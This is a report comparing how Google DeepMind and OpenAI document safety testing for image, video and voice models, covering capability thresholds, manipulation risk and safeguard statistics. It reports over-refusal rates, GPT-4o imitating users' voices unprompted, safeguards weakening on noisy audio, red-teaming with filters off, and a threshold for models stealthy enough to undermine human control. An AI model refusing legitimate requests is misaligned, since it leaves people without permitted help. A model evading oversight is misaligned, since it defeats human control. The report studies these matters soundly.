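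Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes this as one of two main changes. The other is a stricter security standard for models that reach a misuse CCL, meant to protect them from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google also merged misalignment, previously a separate, exploratory section, with machine learning research.

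| Domain in version 3.1 | Critical Capability Level | Tracked Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | The same kind of help, with a material risk of significant harm |
| Cyber | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
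| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control |

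Google says it may add TCLs for other risks. For now, a voice model that manipulated people on a significant but not severe scale wouldn't cross any threshold in the framework.

### Which models Google has to test

Under version 3.1, Google assesses a new "frontier AI model" against these thresholds before first releasing it outside the company. It can skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If the model reaches none of the thresholds, Google considers the risk acceptable and the framework requires nothing more. If it reaches a CCL, Google must add mitigations and write a safety case (an argument that the remaining risk is low enough).

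Google DeepMind defines "frontier model" in a glossary that is new in version 3.1. Such a model is trained on a large dataset, displays "significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks and has high-impact capabilities. Its general capabilities in reasoning and acting as an agent "near or exceed those of other Google models".

Later versions of a model don't automatically need a new assessment. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version needs another full assessment only if it meets two conditions:

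1. It has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

In version 3.0, the first condition was enough to require an assessment, although Google DeepMind could reuse any parts of an earlier one that were still appropriate. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came out in March 2026, while that version was in force. The model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, which outputs only text. Speech was surely a new capability by comparison, so there was a reasonable case that Google DeepMind should have given Flash Live its own assessment.

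The second condition makes sense, because without it Google might have to repeat its bioweapons tests after training a model to generate singing. But it also lets Google decide whether a new kind of output matters. To judge whether a version has changed enough, Google considers where the model came from, its size, its scores on general benchmarks and its modality, so the framework does allow that adding speech output could be relevant.

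Google also says it "may" check whether models that aren't on the frontier need a full assessment. These checks could cover a specialized video or image generator, but Google hasn't committed to them.

### What each card contains

In the table below, "unconfirmed" means that it isn't clear whether Google names the framework in that version of the card.

| Card and version | Framework named | Model tested | Reason for relying on that test |
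|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2, April 2025 | No | Veo 2, for some of the same dangers | Not needed |
| Imagen 4, May 2025 | No | None reported | None |
| Veo 3, May 2025 | No | Veo 3, for some of the same dangers | Not needed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | Probably | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Flash Live is "less capable" |
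| Veo 3.1 Lite, April 2026 | No | None reported | None |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | No, but one link leads to a framework report | None reported | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio, June 2026 | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Live Translate is "less capable" |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio, August 2026 | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash | No "meaningful new" relevant capabilities |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
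| Revised cards for Veo 3 (January 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio (April 2026) and Omni Flash (August 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3.8 Audio, Nano Banana 2.1, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

None of the confirmed entries combines a framework verdict with a test of the model that the card is about.

### The argument from a stronger model

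In the Flash Live card of March 2026, Google DeepMind argues roughly as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro is Google's most generally capable model, and it reached no CCL, even with Deep Think, a mode that gives it more time to reason.
2. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.
3. Flash Live is therefore unlikely to reach any CCL.

Google DeepMind used nearly the same words in its June card for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Version 3.1 of the framework was about two months old by then, but the card links to version 3.0 and doesn't mention TCLs. Google probably copied the passage from the earlier card.

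According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, as both audio models are, so it is not their parent. Using the more capable relative strengthens the argument because its result leaves more room for error.

The second premise is probably true of general ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's most advanced model for complex tasks, while Flash Live has to answer quickly enough to hold a conversation. But Google only says that its "assessments have shown" this. The three sets of scores in the Flash Live card come from audio tests that don't include Gemini 3.1 Pro.

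The bigger problem is the unstated assumption that a model with less general ability is also less capable of everything dangerous. That assumption can be wrong if the weaker model can do something the stronger one can't. For example, Flash Live can talk to people, unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google DeepMind makes similar arguments about models that output only text. Its December 2025 card for Gemini 3 Flash cites its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, and in September 2026 it relied on Gemini 3.7 Flash for its verdict on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The assumption is safer here because the two models in each pair produce the same kind of output.

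### The August wording

Google DeepMind changed the second premise in the August 2026 version of the 3.5 Audio card. The card previously described the audio models as less capable. It now states that none of them has "meaningful new T/CCL-relevant capabilities" or material increases in performance on frontier safety, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This wording closely follows the framework's condition for retesting a new version of a model.

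The old premise ranks the models by overall ability, so it can be true of a model that has gained a dangerous new skill. The new premise rules out such a skill directly. Google can honestly claim this only if it has considered whether speech matters in each domain and decided that it doesn't. If Google did this work, the new premise is a better basis for the conclusion, but Google doesn't explain in the card how it reached that decision.

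The new premise is also weaker in one respect. A model less capable than Gemini 3.7 Flash should be further from the CCLs, but a model with no "material" increase in capability could be just as close to them, or slightly closer. This matters because Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert thresholds for the CBRN and cyber CCLs, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). An alert threshold is set a little below a CCL to warn that a model may soon reach it.

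The CBRN result is also hard to interpret. Google ruled out the lower threshold, the TCL, "with reasonable confidence" because the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete the harmful tasks that Google prioritizes. Yet the model reached the alert threshold for the higher level, the CCL, partly because some experts got accurate and actionable information from it for every stage of both scenarios in the CCL test. Google explains that average scores were modest and that the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. The two tests may also have used different scenarios. Even so, a model at the alert threshold for severe harm would normally be past the threshold for lesser harm.

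The audio card omits all of this and reports only that the two tested models reached no TCL or CCL. The audio models are based on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so they are probably further from the thresholds than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Google no longer says so. Google also shipped Gemini 3.7 Flash with updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, while for the audio models' mitigations it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025.

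The conclusion has a smaller mismatch. Google says the tested models reached no TCL or CCL, but concludes only that the audio models are unlikely to reach a CCL. This may just be careless drafting, because Google's conclusion for Gemini 3.8 Flash a week later covered both levels.

### Would a voice make a model more manipulative?

The argument is most likely to fail for harmful manipulation. The CCL concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behavior "over the course of interactions with the model", which clearly include spoken conversations. A voice can sound warm, worried or confident, and some people may trust it more than text.

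The original argument's conclusion could be wrong even if both its premises are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemini 3.1 Pro changes the minds of 10 people in 100 through written conversation, and that Flash Live, which is less capable, changes only 8. If speech makes Flash Live 50% more persuasive, it changes 12 when it talks. With a manipulation threshold of 11, Flash Live would fail the test even though the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro passed.

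Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.7 Flash for manipulation in studies where human participants had one-on-one conversations with the model. The company found that the model had some ability to influence their beliefs and behavior, but that its overall effect was below the alert threshold. The card doesn't specify whether the participants typed or spoke. Since the model outputs only text, they almost certainly read its replies, unless a separate system read them aloud.

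Google also doesn't publish how far the model fell below the alert threshold. If the model had a tenth of the necessary effect, a voice would be very unlikely to make up the difference, but if it had nine tenths, a modest boost would be enough. Google acknowledges that its tests may not bring out everything the model can do, which is another reason to want a comfortable margin.

It's also possible that speech makes a model less persuasive. People read faster than they listen, so a chatbot can get through more arguments in writing, and a slightly artificial voice may put listeners off. Google could test this by randomly assigning participants to read or hear the same replies from one model, then comparing how much their beliefs changed. A second study with free conversation would show the effects of timing and tone. Google already runs studies of this kind, so neither would be especially hard.

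The August argument avoids the mistake in the example, because a 50% increase in persuasion would presumably count as a meaningful new capability. But Google applied it to three models for which persuasion is hardly a concern, since two only transcribe speech and the third translates what somebody else says. The March card for Flash Live, the model that holds its own conversations, uses the weaker argument.

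### Why the argument mostly works

The best reply on Google's behalf is that most of the thresholds concern knowledge and reasoning, which the ability to speak doesn't improve. Instructions for making a nerve agent are no more useful read aloud, and probably harder to follow, while code for a cyberattack is of little use as speech. Automating AI research and evading human oversight both depend on planning and technical skill. If Gemini 3.1 Pro can't do these things well enough to reach a CCL, a less capable model in the same family that can speak almost certainly can't either.

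Cyber is a partial exception because attackers often deceive people. A model that can talk could phone a company's help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password. But the model would reach the CCL only if it helped with high-impact attacks, and the call is just one step in such an attack.

A second reply is that anyone can already give a text model a voice by connecting it to separate speech software, so native audio didn't create the danger of a talking chatbot, though it is faster and more natural. By the same reasoning, there is also a gap in the tests of the general models. Google DeepMind says in the framework that it tries to test models with appropriate additions, so that it can assess the systems people are likely to build with them, and a voice assistant is an obvious example. If Google had run its manipulation study on Gemini 3.7 Flash with speech software attached, the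 result would tell readers much more about the audio models.

So the argument is convincing for CBRN, machine learning research, misalignment, and nearly all of cyber. For manipulation, Google needs evidence about speech, and the cards contain none. The Frontier Safety Framework describes research on manipulation as "nascent", and Google expects any harm from it to unfold slowly enough for society to respond. That makes the missing evidence less urgent, but it doesn't support a statement that Google is "confident" about every CCL.

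### Do Veo's tests count as framework tests?

The Veo 2 and Veo 3 model cards don't name the Frontier Safety Framework, but Google did test both models for severe risks involving self-replication, tool use, cybersecurity and weapons. These overlap with the domains of the framework's first version, which included autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

Still, readers can't verify that these were framework tests. The framework compares a model with a defined threshold, and neither Veo card mentions one. The finding for Veo 3 was "little evidence" of risk, which isn't the same as finding that the model is below a CCL. The cards also don't mention alert thresholds, which Google would use to decide when a later version of Veo needed evaluating again.

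The Veo tests may be more useful than a verdict under the Frontier Safety Framework would have been. Google asked what someone could do with a video, such as teach hacking or fake a missile strike, and then examined videos that Veo had generated. If it had followed the approach of the audio cards, it would have said only that Veo was less capable than the best Gemini model.

### Does the framework cover video models?

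Veo and Imagen probably fall outside the framework as Google now defines its scope. Veo 3 produces only videos, and Imagen 4 only images. Neither has general reasoning or agentic capabilities close to those of a Gemini model, so neither fits the glossary's definition of a frontier model. Their cards don't mention the framework, which is consistent with that definition, but the definition dates from April 2026, about a year after the cards for Veo 2, Veo 3 and Imagen 4.

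Bringing Veo into the framework wouldn't necessarily help with deepfakes either. The manipulation CCL covers people who interact with the model. Someone who sees a fake video of a politician on social media hasn't interacted with Veo, so the harm doesn't fit the CCL's wording, even if the video misleads millions of people. Google's broader description of the domain, misuse of "high manipulative capabilities" that could cause large-scale harm, could include such a video, but only the CCL has a threshold to test against.

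Gemini Omni Flash is harder to classify. It is clearly more general than Veo, and in the May 2026 card, Google DeepMind calls it a leap forward in world understanding. But its output is video, and the card has no results for reasoning or for acting as an agent, so outsiders can't tell whether it comes close to other Google models in the ways the definition requires.

The card also doesn't name a parent model. If Omni's basic capabilities come from the same training run as a Gemini model, Google should treat it as a version of that model and check whether the ability to make video changes the risks. If Omni comes from a separate run, it may be a new frontier model, which would need its own assessment before release. Google doesn't say whether either case applies.

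Omni's card refers to the framework only through a link on the words "Gemini models", which leads to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Google doesn't claim that Gemini 3 Pro's results apply to Omni. The link is in a sentence that introduces Omni's mitigations, so readers shouldn't take it as an assessment of severe risks.

Google could have fixed this with one sentence saying either that Omni isn't a frontier model under the framework and why, or that it had checked the model and found no need for a full assessment.

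### The newest cards and the latest verdicts

Google DeepMind's index doesn't show whether Google names the framework in its three newest media model cards, which cover Gemini 3.8 Audio, Nano Banana 2.1 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

When the 3.8 Audio card came out in late September, Google DeepMind's most recent confirmed conclusion, from 2 September, was still favorable: Gemini 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL, based on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The August wording would be harder to defend if Google reused it for 3.8 Audio, because this card covers models built for natural conversation and a text-to-speech model that can copy a voice from a short recording. A scripted message could be more persuasive in the copied voice of somebody the listener trusts.

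The index also lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October. If Argon is now Google's most capable model, any later card that relies on the results of the most capable model, including the November card for Omni 1.2 Flash, depends on Argon's results. Whether Argon reached a TCL or CCL is unconfirmed. If it did, Google could no longer say that its most capable model had reached none. Google could instead rely on the results for an older model such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it would then have to show that the new media model had no important capabilities that the older model lacked. That would be difficult for a model that makes video or speech without testing the model itself.

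## How OpenAI documents image, video and voice features

OpenAI publishes its safety results in documents called system cards. When it adds a feature to an existing model, it sometimes extends the card with an addendum. Six of these documents, from August 2024 to September 2026, cover voice, image or video features, and all six give safety results as numbers, unlike Google's cards for Veo 3, Imagen 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Length doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI's card for its video model Sora 2 and Google's card for Imagen 4 each have six numbered pages.

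OpenAI's documents have gaps too. Its three cards from 2026 don't report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, a rate it measured in 2024 and 2025. The Sora 2 card also reports no tests for weapons or hacking, whereas Google ran such tests on Veo.

### Voice tests on GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August 2024, more than a year and a half before Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. GPT-4o takes in and generates speech directly, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The card covers several dangers that Google's audio cards leave out, and for some of them it compares an early version of the model with the one OpenAI released:

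| Desired behavior | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify someone by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies the speaker when it should | 70% | 83% |
| Responds properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

For speaker identification, the model should refuse to name a celebrity who reads a random sentence. But it should answer "Abraham Lincoln" when someone recites "four score and seven years ago", and it may name a speaker if the recording explicitly identifies them. The released model rarely named people it shouldn't, but it wrongly refused about one in six legitimate requests.

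The test on traits also had two parts. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to guess traits that a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence or religion, and to give a hedged answer about traits it might reveal, such as an accent. The released model still got 16% of these wrong. OpenAI gives only one combined score, so readers can't tell whether the errors were prejudiced guesses or overly cautious answers about accents, which would be much less serious.

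During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices, recorded with actors, and adding a classifier that monitors the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier detected all meaningful deviations, in English and in other languages. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

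OpenAI doesn't say how many clips it tested, and without that number a perfect score means little. If the classifier caught all of 30 clips, its true miss rate could still be around 10%, whereas with 3,000 clips it would be around 0.1% at most. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the model copied a voice. Still, Google has published no comparable result for any of its live voice models.

The card also describes outside testing in unusual detail. More than 100 people from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o between March and June 2024. Ten of them started with an early version limited to single exchanges, and 65 tested the iPhone app in the last phase. They looked for problems such as impersonation, fraud and emotional attachment, and OpenAI turned some of what they found into repeatable tests.

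### Can a text test be reused for speech?

OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech model, and played the audio to GPT-4o. Google did much the same for a capability test of Flash Live, but has published no safety results from this method.

The card contains two sets of results, and they don't agree:

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs, main text | 95% | 93% |
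| Safe outputs, appendix | 99% | 100% |
| Harmless requests answered, main text | 81% | 82% |
| Harmless requests answered, appendix | 89% | 91% |

OpenAI describes the method for both tables in almost the same words and doesn't explain why the results differ. The prompts may have been different, or one table may be out of date. Readers therefore can't tell whether the voice model broke the rules on about 7% of these prompts or on practically none. Both tables still support OpenAI's main conclusion that GPT-4o refuses harmful requests about as reliably in speech as in writing.

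This conclusion covers only clean, synthetic speech. OpenAI says its converted prompts lack the background noise, cross-talk and varied intonation of real conversations. It also saw "anecdotal evidence" that the safeguards got weaker when the audio was poor or had echoes, or when someone interrupted the model. It gives no figures, although it could have added noise to the same prompts and run them again.

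OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English-language voice samples from people in a wide range of countries and compared the results with those for three of its own preset voices. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the human samples on four capability tests, but the difference wasn't significant, and its safety behavior didn't vary. Google's cards for Gemini 3.5 Audio only warn that the translation model can struggle with non-native accents.

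### GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), dated 8 July, covers GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. These models replace the ones behind Advanced Voice Mode and can listen while they speak. OpenAI built two new sets of tests for them. One uses recordings from users who agreed to share their conversations, and the other uses synthetic speech written to target difficult cases. The scores below are for the larger model and its predecessor, where 1 is perfect:

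| Category | Real users: old model | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: old model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
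| Hate | Not given | Not given | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not given | Not given | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did much better than the old model on synthetic prompts but somewhat worse on recordings of real users. OpenAI says the drop isn't statistically significant, but readers can't check this because it doesn't give the number of recordings. It also explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. That is a good reason to give the recordings more weight than the synthetic prompts, since emotional reliance develops over long conversations. In 2024, OpenAI only described this risk, after noticing testers say things like "This is our last day together" to GPT-4o.

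For the test on real recordings, OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that response. It's unclear whether the model received the audio or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test would miss anything conveyed by tone of voice.

Internal and external red teamers also tested the models in three rounds, with the surrounding filters switched off. The tests covered childlike voices, impersonation, speaker identification, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the models' behavior on voice cloning and impersonation complied with its policies by default, and that its fixes for other problems were robust. It gives no figures for these results, so readers know less about how GPT-Live handles speaker identification and copied voices than about how GPT-4o does.

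### Images: what each safeguard adds

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), dated 25 March, covers the image generator built into GPT-4o. A request to this generator passes through up to three safeguards. The chat model can refuse to start, a filter can block the prompt, and another filter can block the finished picture. OpenAI tested the two filters by themselves and then together with the chat model's refusals:

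| Source of the prompts | Safeguards | Safe outputs | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | Filters | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Outside red teamers | Filters and refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red teaming | Filters | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Automated red teaming | Filters and refusals | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters and refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

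On the red teamers' prompts, adding refusals reduced unsafe outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. Both effects were larger on prompts about violent, abusive and hateful images, where unsafe outputs fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. With both rates, people can argue about whether the extra safety justified the extra wrongful refusals. Google acknowledged this trade-off in its Veo reports but published neither rate.

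The worst safety scores are for real-world scenarios, where about 7% of outputs broke a rule. This is surprising because the other prompts came from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Subtle requests may get past filters that catch blatant ones, though OpenAI doesn't comment on the result. OpenAI chose the examples from its safety categories, so the figure doesn't mean that 7% of the images people made in ChatGPT were harmful.

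Some of the detailed scores are hard to accept as they stand. OpenAI reports a safety score of 99.9% for instructions for illicit activities, but it had only 25 examples written by people in that category. If each example passed or failed once, the highest score below 100% would be 96%. OpenAI may have run each example many times, but it doesn't say so.

**Photographs of children.** When the generator launched, OpenAI didn't allow users to edit photographs of children, and it used a classifier to detect them. On a test set of close to 4,000 images, the classifier recognized 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic images of children, missing about 33. One in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, such as a young-looking adult, because OpenAI had tuned it to err towards labelling people as children. For Imagen 4, Google reported only that its tests covered child safety.

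OpenAI also measured bias against DALL·E 3, its previous image model. For prompts that describe one person without specifying gender or race:

| Share of people in the images | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived as male | 86% | 79% |
| Perceived as white | 90% | 67% |
| Perceived as Black | 0% | 19% |
| Perceived as East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

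OpenAI concludes from the variety of the images that GPT-4o is less biased on all of its metrics, and by that measure it is right. But the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%, and from 13% to 4% in pictures of groups. Very dark skin was absent, which is similar to Google's result for Imagen 3, where the two darkest tones made up 0.3% of the images. The companies used different prompts and grouped the tones differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

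### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the base rate

In April 2026, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gave the kind of figure that is missing from Google's Gemini cards. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, counted how many images broke a rule, and then counted how many of those its safeguards caught. It did this for the standard model and for a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws:

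| | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke a rule | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the safeguards | 658 of 685 (96.1%) | 406 of 464 (87.5%) |
| Got through | 27 (0.9% of all images) | 58 (0.8% of all images) |

Thinking mode produced far fewer bad images than the standard model, because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. The bad images it did produce were harder to catch, and its safeguards missed one in eight. Any one of these percentages would therefore be misleading by itself. The catch rates alone would make thinking mode look much more dangerous, and the last row alone would make the two modes look practically the same. If the filters failed or a customer got around them, the standard model would be more dangerous.

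In standard mode, the check on the finished image caught 87.3% of the bad images by itself, while the check on the prompt would have caught 77.2%. The two overlapped a lot, with the prompt check adding only 60 images that the image check had missed.

The card's main omission is wrongful refusals, which OpenAI had measured for GPT-4o's image generator a year earlier. It also doesn't mention outside red teamers. The thinking-mode sample is also less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI reached 6,944 by running the same 3,112 prompts more than once.

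OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, compares two newer models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with Images 2.0. Unsafe images got through on 1.09% of prompts for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, against 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI tested these differences and reports that none was statistically significant. This is commendable, because Sunburst's measured rate was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, and OpenAI could easily have presented that as an improvement.

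OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the smallest test sets consistent with its percentages are 193 prompts for sexual content and 39 for extremism. If those are the real sizes, Sunburst let through one sexual image where Images 2.0 let through four, and Sunburst's perfect score on extremism compares with one failure for Images 2.0. Both new models did slightly worse than the old one on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. None of these differences is large enough to show that a model has changed.

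### Sora 2

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is the closest equivalent to Google's Veo 3 card, because both models generate video with sound. It came out on 30 September 2025, four months after the Veo 3 card. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts through red teaming and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, meaning one that doesn't refuse requests. It then graded the videos and checked how well its filters separated the unsafe ones from the harmless ones:

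| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

These scores measure how well the filters catch unsafe videos and don't show how often the model produces them. If 1,000 violent prompts produced 200 unsafe videos, the filters would miss about ten, but if the same prompts produced only 20, the filters would miss about one. OpenAI doesn't say how many unsafe videos Sora 2 produced in the tests, though it later published the equivalent base rate for Images 2.0. It also doesn't break down the "thousands" of prompts by category.

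OpenAI lists misuse of a person's likeness and deceptive videos as major concerns in the card, but of the six categories it scores, only sexual content involves likeness. No score covers fake videos of politicians or scams. For child safety, OpenAI refers readers to the card for the first Sora, much as Google refers readers to older cards. OpenAI doesn't report any test of bias, while Google at least disclosed that Veo 3 skewed towards lighter skin.

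The filters have another gap in how they handle sound. They scan transcripts of the audio, so they can detect hate speech but not whether a harmless sentence was spoken in a real person's voice without their permission.

OpenAI relied more on restrictions than on tests for these problems. When Sora 2 launched, users couldn't upload videos for editing. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photographs of people, and blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through its "cameo" feature. Google similarly held back speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash. Such restrictions can work better than a filter, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers got around them.

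The card is now mainly of historical interest. According to a notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the Sora product has not been available since 26 April 2026.

### Weapons, hacking and persuasion

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's counterpart to the Frontier Safety Framework. It sets thresholds for severe risks, and a model that crosses the "High" threshold needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has applied it very differently from one media model to another.

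OpenAI tested GPT-4o for cybersecurity risks, biological threats and the ability to act autonomously, but only with text. It rated all of these risks low. Google's testing for Flash Live was similar, except that Google didn't run the tests on the model it was releasing.

The exception was persuasion, which OpenAI tested in a study of GPT-4o's voice with more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Some heard a recorded clip of the model or a human, and others had a conversation with one or the other. The model's clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, both effects had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low and the risk from text as just inside the medium range.

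Google needs this kind of evidence for its claim that Flash Live is unlikely to reach the threshold for harmful manipulation. The evidence suggests that a voice didn't make GPT-4o dangerously persuasive. But OpenAI measured different outcomes in its text and voice studies and didn't compare people who heard the model's replies with people who read them, so it didn't isolate the effect of speech. The result is also about a model from 2024.

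Google added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025 but has published no test of a voice model against it. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, and its 2026 cards list only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. The GPT-Live card has no persuasion study, although GPT-Live is designed to make conversation feel more natural.

OpenAI also uses comparisons with other models to justify not running some tests. The launch of image generation in GPT-4o "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations", according to a footnote in the OpenAI addendum. Yet in the same document, OpenAI warns that without safeguards the feature could provide schematics for making weapons. For GPT-Live, OpenAI didn't run its self-improvement tests because the models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, one of its text models. Google makes essentially the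 same argument for Flash Live, and OpenAI's version is just as convincing where AI research is concerned.

Images 2.0 is a good example of why it can be worth testing the new kind of output. OpenAI asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a beginner make dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert check them. The expert found a few accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with High capability in biology, including a filter on every image going in or out. Google had found Veo 2 too poor at chemistry and biology to be useful for this, but Veo 2 was a video model from a year earlier. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which is designed to render text well, Google relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

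OpenAI didn't run a cyber test on Images 2.0 because it reasoned that an image model can't write and execute code, but it did run one for Images 2.5. It took its existing biology and cyber tests for language models, prompted the image models to draw a picture containing their reasoning and a final answer, and graded that answer. Neither model reached the High threshold in either area, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards as a precaution.

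This is a clever way to reuse a text test, but it may underestimate the risk. Pictures are often useful because they show things that are hard to put into words, like how to assemble a piece of equipment. A test that marks only written answers doesn't measure this. It may also mark a correct answer wrong because the model misspelled it. The expert review of Images 2.0 was closer to the real danger, but the Images 2.5 card doesn't mention repeating it, even though OpenAI advertises more accurate infographics.

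OpenAI reports no tests of this kind for video. The Sora 2 card doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework and has no results on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or on cybersecurity. The introduction to the *Sora System Card*, which covers the earlier model, gives misuse of likeness and misleading or explicit videos as examples of new risks, but not weapons or hacking. Google describes what Veo got wrong about missiles, shielding and laboratory work, but the Sora 2 card has no equivalent description. OpenAI claims that Sora 2 has more accurate physics than earlier models. If it does, some of Google's reasons for considering Veo safe might not apply to Sora 2.

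### The documents side by side

The table counts Google's Veo 3 technical report together with its model card. "Unconfirmed" means it isn't clear whether the document covers the point.

| Document | Safety results as numbers | Test set described | Results without safeguards | Wrongful refusals | Outside testers | Severe-risk verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (voice), August 2024 | Yes | Yes, few counts | Partly, for an early version | Yes | More than 100 | Medium, mostly from text tests |
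| GPT-4o (images), March 2025 | Yes | Yes, some counts | No, but split by safeguard | Yes | Yes | Relies on earlier GPT-4o tests |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, no counts by category | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, with counts | Yes | No | One expert, affiliation not given | Treated as High in biology |
| GPT-Live, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, no counts | No | No | Yes | Not High |
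| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Yes | Partly, no counts | Partly | No | None mentioned | Not High, but treated as High in biology |
| Veo 3, card and technical report | No | Partly | No | No | Unclear | None, but tests on weapons and cyber |
| Imagen 4, May 2025 | No | No | No | No | None mentioned | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | No | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | Relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
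| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 | No | No | No | No | None mentioned | Relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro |

OpenAI comes out ahead on nearly every question, but the table leaves out some things that Google does better.

Google reports much more than OpenAI about how well its models work. It gives win rates, the number of prompts and the names of competing models, including for tests that its own models lost. OpenAI's documents on images, Sora 2 and GPT-Live have no quality scores.

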